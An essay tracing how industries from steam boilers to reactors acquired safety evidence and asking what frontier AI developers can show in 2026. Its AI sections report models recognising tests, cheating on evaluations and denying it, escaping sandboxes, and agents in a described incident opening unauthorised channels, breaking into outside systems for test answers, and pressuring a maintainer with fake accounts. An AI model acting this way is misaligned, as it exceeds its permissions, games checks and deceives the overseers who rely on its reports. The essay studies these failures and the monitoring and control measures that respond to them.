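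| X-ray machines, 1896 | Operators who looked healthy | Limits on a dose that instruments could measure, 1934 | No single accident; decades of burns and cancers | 38 |
| Radium paint, about 1915 | Patients who seemed to tolerate radium | Breath tests and a limit on radium in the body, 1941 | Deaths of dial painters in the 1920s | About 25 |
| Sulfa drugs in the US, 1936 | Whatever tests the maker chose to do | Evidence of safety before sale, 1938 | Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | 2 |
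| Jet airliners, 1952 | A cabin that survived twice its normal pressure | Fatigue test on a complete, unused cabin, 1956 | Two Comet crashes, 1954 | 4 |
| Thalidomide, 1957 | Rodents that survived huge doses | American approval based on controlled studies, 1962 | Birth defects, mostly in Europe, recognized in 1961 | 5 |
| Power reactors, about 1960 | Worst-case analysis | Search for weak points at every American plant, often by probabilistic risk assessment, 1988 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost 30 |
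| Space Shuttle, 1981 | Lists of critical parts and engineers' judgment | Risk assessment of a whole mission, 1995 | Challenger, 1986 | 14 |
| Therac-25, 1982 | A fault tree that left out programming errors | Safeguards independent of the computer, 1987 | Six overdoses, 1985–87 | 5 |
| Deepwater wells, mid-1990s | Few blowouts | Capping stack tried out on the deep seabed, 2012 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Almost 20 |

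The gap was shortest, at two to five years, for the drugs, the Comet and the Therac-25. In each case a maker or a regulator could take the product out of use with one decision. Boilers and X-ray tubes belonged to thousands of owners, and for decades nobody had clear authority over them.

However, a technology can harm many people even when the gap is short. Steamboat explosions killed some 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate repeated in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Thalidomide injured about 10,000 children in roughly four years.

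### Steam boilers

In 1817, a year after the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat, a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting each with two safety valves, one of them locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the advice, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. Congress did not require tests and a locked valve until 1852.

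Engineers did not understand why boilers exploded. Some believed water decomposed inside an overheated boiler and the hydrogen blew up. Others thought cold water flashed into explosive steam when it touched hot metal. After an explosion killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Its researchers watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up boilers in a quarry. They found that adding water to a hot boiler lowered the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one.

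In 1836 the institute sent Congress its results and proposed inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress passed a law only after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. The law gave inspectors no standard to apply, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. The 1852 law was much stronger. It put inspectors on the government payroll and required them to license engineers and to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

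Langlois and colleagues measured explosions relative to the distance people travelled. By their figures, the average rate fell by about four-fifths between 1825–29 and 1847–51, before the stronger law. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. After 1852, the rate was a little over a third of that expected from the earlier trend.

They suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their own figures support this only weakly. The Franklin Institute's findings first reached a wide readership in 1849, when the Patent Office printed long extracts in 10,000 copies of a report, but a statistical test found no significant drop from 1850. The clear drop came with the 1852 law. Small improvements by boilermakers and crews probably explain most of the earlier decline.

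The federal law did not cover factories. In 1850 a boiler explosion at a factory in Hague Street, Manhattan, killed more than 60 people, and regulators adopted rules based on a national code only after another 65 years and thousands more explosions, according to *George Herman Babcock*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). There were 159 boiler explosions in 1880, the year ASME was founded. Its founders mainly wanted to exchange technical information and meet socially and not, as legend has it, to stop the explosions, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

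In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state had enacted boiler rules by 1908, and ASME published its first Boiler Code in 1914. According to Design World, companies objected that the government was interfering in private business, and some opposed any limit on steam pressure.

### Elixir sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label implied that the product contained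 alcohol, which it did not. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938 Congress passed a new law requiring companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. The company regarded the drug as exceptionally safe because rodents survived very large doses, but it had not tested its effects on embryos. Thalidomide caused severe malformations, especially of the arms and legs, and doctors linked them to the drug in late 1961.

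The FDA did not approve thalidomide for sale in those years. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, turned down the American distributor's application in November 1960 because its evidence of safety was inadequate. She kept asking for more, especially after she read a report of nerve damage in February 1961. The distributor had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, so some American children were injured, but far fewer than in Europe. Kelsey could insist on evidence, and so limit the harm, because of the law passed after the elixir deaths of 1937.

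In 1962 Congress went further and required controlled studies showing that a drug works. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning for drug reform for years, largely over prices. The thalidomide scandal won his reforms the votes they needed, although proof of effectiveness had little to do with what was wrong with that drug.

### Methods that existed before the accident

In most of these cases, someone had proposed the method before the accident that made people adopt it. WASH-1400, the risk study of American reactors, came out four years before Three Mile Island. NASA had abandoned similar calculations in the 1960s. Britain's Air Registration Board proposed repeated pressure tests for cabins in 1953, before either Comet crash. Canada's regulator asked for an independent sensor on the Therac-25's turntable more than a year before the last overdose.

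The accidents mainly changed who had to justify themselves. After Challenger, managers had to explain why they didn't have a risk assessment, whereas previously an engineer who wanted one had to explain why it was worth the money. Radium is an exception, because doctors worked out how to measure radium in living people while they were investigating the injuries.

Lawsuits did less to improve assurance than one might expect. The 1838 steamboat law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, yet few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. The dial painters' lawsuit produced evidence, including radium found in an exhumed body, but the threat of lawsuits had given their employer a reason to delay an unfavourable report.

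Insurers have a stronger motive to prevent accidents, because they pay for them. The company now called HSB began combining boiler insurance with inspections in the 1860s. There was still about one boiler explosion a day in 1897, but the United States had many more boilers by then, so the total does not show whether the inspections worked. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh the carelessness that comes from being insured. Trout, who works for a company that specializes in AI insurance, thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that injure outsiders. Insurers were of limited use for the first nuclear reactors, because no group of them would cover more than a small part of the worst possible loss.

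Outside scientists often found the cause. Harrison Martland found it for radium, and Richard Feynman helped find it for Challenger. They had influence because people had already died. The Franklin Institute had equally good evidence in 1836, but Congress set it aside for two years.

### Disasters that changed little

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing well over 1,000 people. It is still the worst maritime disaster in American history, but the United States had no national code for factory boilers until half a century later. In 2010 the oil industry was still using much the same methods to stop a blowout as it had during the Ixtoc blowout of 1979. West Germany, where most of the children harmed by thalidomide were born, did not pass a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until 1976.

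Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson reported that engineers still often replaced hardware backups and interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them.

A disaster seems more likely to bring reform if a workable method is ready and an official body has the power to impose it. In 1905 Massachusetts could write rules for its own factories. After the Therac-25 accidents, the FDA could demand changes to that machine, but no authority could tell engineers in every industry when to trust software. This explanation fits the cases, though such explanations are easy to construct afterwards.

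### The operators' own inspectors

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives hear how their plants compare. An insurer that the companies own also considers the grades when setting premiums. The companies cooperate because another accident at anyone's plant could turn the public against all of them.

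American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. INPO wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO's method can also fail. Both INPO and federal inspectors missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

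Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that letting companies assess themselves has "a checkered track record in many industries". INPO is a partial exception because competitors evaluate each plant and a government regulator can close it. AECL, which made the Therac-25, investigated complaints about its own machine without oversight from competitors or an effective regulator.

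### What the table leaves out

Historians mostly study technologies that had famous accidents. Suppose 100 technologies go into use before anyone can show they are safe, and five have a disaster. Someone who studies only those five may find a disaster behind every reform, even if most of the other 95 acquired good methods without one. The table has this selection problem. It is good evidence that industries often ignored available methods until people died, but it can't show how often that happens.

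In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why dangerous civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States. Their best example was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes between organisms. In the mid-1970s, people feared that altered bacteria might escape and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required the rest to use secure laboratories and organisms that were unlikely to survive outside them. Researchers then tested some of the worst possibilities, and when the results were reassuring, the agency relaxed its rules step by step. By 1988, thousands of experiments had caused no known illness.

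The table omits quiet successes like this one. It is hard to interpret because the research might have been harmless without precautions. Abandoned technologies are even harder to judge. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so nobody knows what accidents it would have had or what benefits the country gave up.

Morone and Woodhouse may also have been too generous about the American record. They were concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and they cited estimates that chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4 to 10 percent of cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer each year in the mid-1980s, so that would be roughly 18,000 to 46,000 of them. They attributed much of this to asbestos, mining and other occupational hazards, not to the synthetic chemicals that worried the public.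 But asbestos was also an industrial product, and it never looked like a catastrophe because it killed people slowly and separately.

### The case for learning in use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks usually makes life safer. He had set out much of the argument in a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began (Wildavsky 1979, in *Trial Without Error*). He reasoned that people cannot know all the effects of a new machine until they use it. If they must rule out every harm first, they will never use it or make the mistakes that would teach them to improve it. He wrote that the steam engine "would never have survived such a test".

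His second argument was that people can imagine endless harms, and money spent guarding against all of them is not available for dealing with the harm that actually occurs. Expensive precautions also drive out small competitors, leaving society dependent on a few large organizations, where an unexpected mistake does more damage. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, and he wanted a variety of energy sources so that no single failure would be crippling. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

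The benefits a society forgoes are easy to overlook. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, two more years of testing would lead to 2,000 deaths, but nobody can name those people as they can the victims of a bad drug. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, makes a similar point.

The steamboat figures partly support Wildavsky, since travel became much safer before effective regulation. But people died in the process, and after thirty years of explosions many people on the rivers still did not know what caused them. The Franklin Institute learned more about the causes by bursting a few boilers in experiments where nobody would get hurt.

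### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty, the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, other people have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Learning in use reveals the harm but does not make the technology easier to change. NASA learned from Challenger that its crews needed a way to escape during launch, but by then it had built the Shuttle without one.

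The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the dilemma is real but often less severe than Collingridge feared. Regulation usually arrives late and then catches up. It works best when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, because officials can regulate a harm such as smoke without understanding everything about the factory that produces it. It has also worked for airliners and reactors, where a fairly small number of expert organizations can build precautions into equipment and routines. The article adds that catching up is good enough only if society can recover from the harm done during the delay.

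Van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that Collingridge favoured experimenting in small steps, with technologies that remain easy to change. Collingridge and Wildavsky both believed in trial and error, but Collingridge was more worried that people would be unable to correct their errors.

Morone and Woodhouse argue that trial and error works only if errors are "bearably mild" and clear information about them arrives fairly soon. If a technology does not meet these conditions, they advise changing how it is introduced until it does. A containment building makes an accident milder, tests provide some of the information earlier, and pilot projects make causes easier to identify. Morone and Woodhouse recommend starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as knowledge improves, as happened with recombinant DNA. American reactor rules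 mostly became stricter over time, which is harder because each new requirement applies to plants that companies have already paid for.

Van de Poel treats the introduction of any unfamiliar technology as an experiment on society, and adapts the ethics of medical research to it. His sixteen conditions include first trying other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, monitoring the results, expanding gradually and being willing to stop. Others concern fairness. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, the people exposed should be informed and able to withdraw, and vulnerable people should have extra protection. He does not require everyone's individual consent, because one person could then veto a technology that benefits millions. In his letter, Wildavsky says much less about who is harmed while society learns. Doctors learned much of what they know about radium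 in the body from the harm it did to the dial painters, whose consent nobody had sought. But some of van de Poel's conditions are hard to meet. For example, a family living beside a reactor can withdraw only by moving.

### Small, noticed, reversible and acted on

These writers largely agree that learning in use is acceptable if errors are small and people notice them, can reverse the decisions that led to them, and do so. No one can reverse a death, so being able to reverse a decision mostly means still being able to change or withdraw the technology.

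Each condition failed in at least one case in the table. The Deepwater Horizon spill was large. Dial painters and the mothers who took thalidomide suffered harm that nobody recognized for years. Reactors and the Shuttle were very expensive to change once built. NASA noticed the damaged O-rings and could have stopped flying, but did not act on the warning.

The Comet met the conditions better than most. There were few aircraft, a crash was impossible to miss, and the airline stopped flying them the day after the crash. But the investigators suspected fire, and a second aircraft was lost after flights resumed. Morone and Woodhouse ask for information that is clear as well as prompt because noticing an error is not enough if people misunderstand its cause.

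The elixir case largely met three of the conditions. Doctors noticed the deaths within weeks, inspectors recovered most of the remaining stock, and Congress changed the law within a year. The elixir still killed more than 100 people, and a simple, cheap test on animals would have revealed the danger. Wildavsky's argument does not require skipping such a test.

The main remaining disagreement is about technologies whose first serious error might be very large. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm instead of waiting to learn from it. But deciding beforehand which technologies could cause such harm requires the kind of prediction he distrusted.

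## What evidence of safety exists for frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI test their models for dangers before release and publish long reports on the results. The maker of the sulfanilamide elixir, by contrast, never checked whether it was poisonous. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers the model's training, its safeguards, tests by outside experts and the risk that people could misuse it to make weapons or attack computers. By late 2026, developers had some evidence of almost every kind that older industries relied on. This evidence was strong for common, minor failures but weak for rare, severe ones.

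### Tests before release

In a pre-release evaluation, testers give a model a task and record what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network, and others look for bad behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They did this work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release. Companies take part voluntarily. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI access to its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, although similar American organizations received early access.

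An AI model, unlike an aircraft cabin, may recognize that it is being tested. A model that can do this and is capable of deception might behave well in tests and differently after release (Apollo Research, 2026). In December 2026 AISI published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

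If a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its rate of misbehaviour. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and may have behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 count, and the bound rises to 7.5 percent.

This calculation is pessimistic because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures, which show that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and in between 32 and 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. In the article, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or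 in which direction. A safety argument needs both. Tests make a model look safer than it is if suspicion makes it more careful, and more dangerous if it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

Bad results are less affected by this problem than good ones, because a model that misbehaves in a test has shown that it can misbehave, even if it suspected it was being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported on five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

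Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, but this is becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. Models can therefore do more of their reasoning without producing text for testers to read.

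AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning.

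### Capability thresholds

Developers rely on capability thresholds for the worst cases. These are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers set the thresholds in advance, test new models against them and commit to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. All the frontier AI companies had published frameworks of this kind by September 2025, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025).

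If a model is below a capability threshold, the argument for its safety is that it cannot do the harm in question, whatever its users want. Once it passes the threshold, its safety depends on safeguards. Reactor safety shifted similarly in the 1960s, from relying on containment to relying on emergency cooling.

In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners could use it.

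Researchers test safeguards by trying to get round them. In December 2025 the British government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. But every system they tested was still vulnerable. Needing several hours of expert work hinders casual users but is only a small obstacle to a determined group, especially one that can share its method afterwards.

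AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) studied the models with their cybersecurity safeguards off, and notes that the results do not describe how the models perform in public use. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to find the worst a model could do, but someone still has to show that the safeguards would stop the model from doing it.

Thresholds also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Mylius found that companies identify dangers through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and describe no systematic method for finding others. The partial meltdown at Fermi 1 showed that reactor designers' lists of possible accidents had the same weakness.

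### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

A threshold does not measure how likely a disaster is. Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate this by adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, proposed a framework in which assessors trace paths from a model's abilities to harm in the world, choose a band for the likelihood and severity of each harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. In a pilot study the same year, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues gave experts information from a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked them to estimate probabilities.

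The numbers in risk assessments of frontier AI rest mainly on expert judgment. Reactor analysts also had to guess at some probabilities, but they could look up how often pumps and valves had failed. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

Errors in the guesses multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things: somebody attempts an attack in a given year, a model provides crucial help, the safeguards miss it, and the attack works. If experts give each a probability of one in ten, the estimated risk is one in 10,000 per year. If all four guesses are three times too low, the true risk is about one in 123, and if all are three times too high, one in 810,000. The steps may also not be independent, because a group determined enough to attempt an attack is more likely to get past the safeguards.

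An assessment like this can still be useful for deciding where to focus effort, for instance by showing that most of the estimated risk depends on one safeguard. It cannot yet support a claim that the total risk is acceptably low.

### A billion users

More than a billion people use frontier AI, so it has built up a record of use much faster than aircraft or reactors did. Developers can use this record to measure common harms very precisely. Suppose, using invented figures, that people have a billion conversations a day with AI models, and that reviewers check a random sample of 10 million and find dangerous medical advice in 1,000, a rate of one in 10,000. Chance would rarely change the count by more than about 60, so the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percent, provided that the reviewers recognize bad advice. If a new version halved the rate, the developer would know within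 days.

If people had a trillion such conversations without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate would be three catastrophes per trillion conversations. At a billion conversations a day, that allows about one catastrophe a year. A trillion conversations is less than three years of use at that pace, which is too short a record to rule out an event that happens once every ten years.

This calculation also assumes that the models and their uses stay the same, but the models are becoming more capable and people are giving them more to do. A model that could not carry out a serious cyberattack provided no evidence about what a more capable model would do.

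The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization. These measures would produce evidence under real conditions, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. They would give warning of a catastrophe only if smaller failures came first and someone acted on them.

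### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and ran them in sandboxes with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and into part of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model did most of this. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and it announced its involvement the next day.

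The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Many agents already had an answer that would have counted as correct, but they continued because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not. Earlier training had rewarded similar shortcuts. Some agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical in their reasoning.

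OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke out. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others getting onto the internet. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board.

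*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI companies treat past success as proof of safety. OpenAI's account better fits another of the paper's explanations, that information about danger does not reach the people who can act on it. NASA's managers knew about the damaged O-rings and accepted them, whereas the people handling OpenAI's outage did not know an important fact.

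Mylius had also described similar failures beforehand, in 2025, when he applied a method called systems-theoretic process analysis to an AI agent working inside an AI company. Analysts using this method ask what would happen if each command in a system was never given, did harm, came at the wrong time, lasted too long, or stopped too soon. His examples of hazards included an agent setting up unauthorized communication channels, and his examples of unsafe actions included staff being slow to shut an agent down.

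OpenAI made several changes:

- It paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.
- It now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at or above a certain level of ability use tools in training or evaluations. Such monitors had not been running on the tests in July. OpenAI found that its current ones would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.
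- After the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.
- It is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an independent investigation on the same day that OpenAI published its account. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

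AISI had an incident of its own that month while testing Mythos 5 with internet access and without cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. It no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

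In these cases, testing exposed outsiders to the models without the safeguards planned for public release, though developers usually think of testing as the step before anyone is exposed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If they were right, an accident revealed this ability before OpenAI had adequate protection against it.

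Investigators of the Hugging Face hack had far more evidence than those who studied the Therac-25 overdoses, because the AI agents had left written reasoning. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of this reasoning, unlike METR's report, though OpenAI's shorter account quotes some. The reports explain how this failure happened, but not how often other failures will occur. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public products could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely in the same kind of test. Unlike AECL's claim about the Therac-25's new switch, that figure comes from an experiment, but it applies only to a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about.

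### Six models in seven months

The Boeing 737 took fifty years to reach its fourth generation, while Anthropic released a new model about every six weeks on average between early April and mid-November 2026. It released at least six in that period, some only to selected partners: Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. This counts Fable and Mythos versions of the same model as one.

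If the record restarted with every model, as Littlewood suggests for repaired safety-critical software, it would provide almost no evidence about catastrophes. Six weeks without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 26 a year.

Developers can reply that experience with one model is evidence about the next, because successive models share much of their architecture, training methods and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists "experience with prior models" among the evidence in its April 2026 risk report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 described alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in terms of its change from an earlier assessment.

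The reply is convincing for parts that stay the same. If two models use the same filter to block questions about biological weapons, and people try to get round it in the same ways, the filter's record with the first model is good evidence for the second. The reply is less convincing for the models' behaviour, which can change sharply. In one set of AISI's tests, models continued sabotage they had apparently already begun. Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions in 65 percent of these cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI did not know why. A monitor that worked well on the older models could have missed much more on the new one.

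The review *Claude Mythos The System Card* objects to the argument that somebody would have noticed if Opus 4.6 had acted on dangerous inclinations. That might be true of Opus 4.6, but a more capable successor could be better at hiding such inclinations. Barkett and colleagues would treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and require separate evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

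Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of even a thorough outside audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and users change what they do. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They also describe four levels of assurance for such audits. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

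## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Airliners and reactors change slowly, while an AI audit's findings can go out of date within weeks. Specialists disagree about how much AI developers can learn from older industries. Some assurance engineers think the established methods largely apply but AI companies use them badly. Other writers think the main lesson is how organizations drift into disaster. Some AI safety researchers doubt that any company will produce a strong safety case for very capable AI in time.

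### Established methods, badly used

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical software for decades, describe the engineering of a system such as an autopilot in eight steps:

1. Describe the surroundings in which the system will work.
2. State what effect it should have on them.
3. Look for circumstances in which it could do harm.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
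5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the requirements.
8. Argue in a safety case that all of this is enough.

By their account, poor verification in step 7 has not caused any accidents in modern aircraft. The accidents, such as those of the 737 MAX, came from hazards that the safety requirements did not cover and that step 5 should have caught.

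Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for an AI model because nobody knows in detail how it produces its answers. The first five are also difficult for a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. In the frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined, developers mainly tested the model and adjusted it when it misbehaved. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a separate program that checks what the model does and blocks anything unsafe. Guards suit tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow can show whether a reactor is within safe limits, but nobody has a similarly short list of measurements for a model that both gives medical advice and writes software.

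Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping safeguards called classifiers, programs that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But classifiers are trained models too, so engineers can't verify them as thoroughly as a simple conventional program.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object mainly to the timing of AI developers' safety cases, which tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. In older industries, safety work starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers try to remove each hazard, reduce the risk from any they cannot remove, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For biological weapons, an AI developer might keep dangerous material out of the training data where possible, train the model to refuse related requests, add further safeguards,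 and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues expect such record-keeping to transfer easily, but they doubt that mathematical proof and many numerical methods will work for systems this large and unpredictable.

They also point out that if a model could end humanity, the harm looks infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would be intolerable. They propose applying the British rule that operators must reduce a risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the loss is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, so the rule can't set a limit until somebody puts a finite value on human survival.

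### What three disasters can prove

Barkett and colleagues focus more on companies than on the methods they use. They identify four conditions behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, barriers that keep information from decision makers, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. FAA managers, for instance, overruled their engineers' concerns about the MAX. Barkett and colleagues see all four conditions in AI companies and argue that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

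Three well-documented disasters can show how such drift happens, but not how often it leads to disaster. Suppose 1,000 organizations run dangerous technologies, ten of them have a disaster, and all ten had the four conditions beforehand. If 40 of the other 990 also had the conditions, an organization with them has a 20 percent risk of disaster. If 490 did, the risk is only 2 percent. Someone who studies only the ten disasters can't tell which figure is right.

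Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same habits in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it more plausible that AI companies have these habits, but it also suggests that the habits are common in organizations that never have a catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof of drift in AI companies. They propose checking whether changes to the companies' safety policies follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift.

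### What a nuclear analogy can do

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about AI's dangers more than people disagreed about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against failed policies, and make ambitious proposals respectable.

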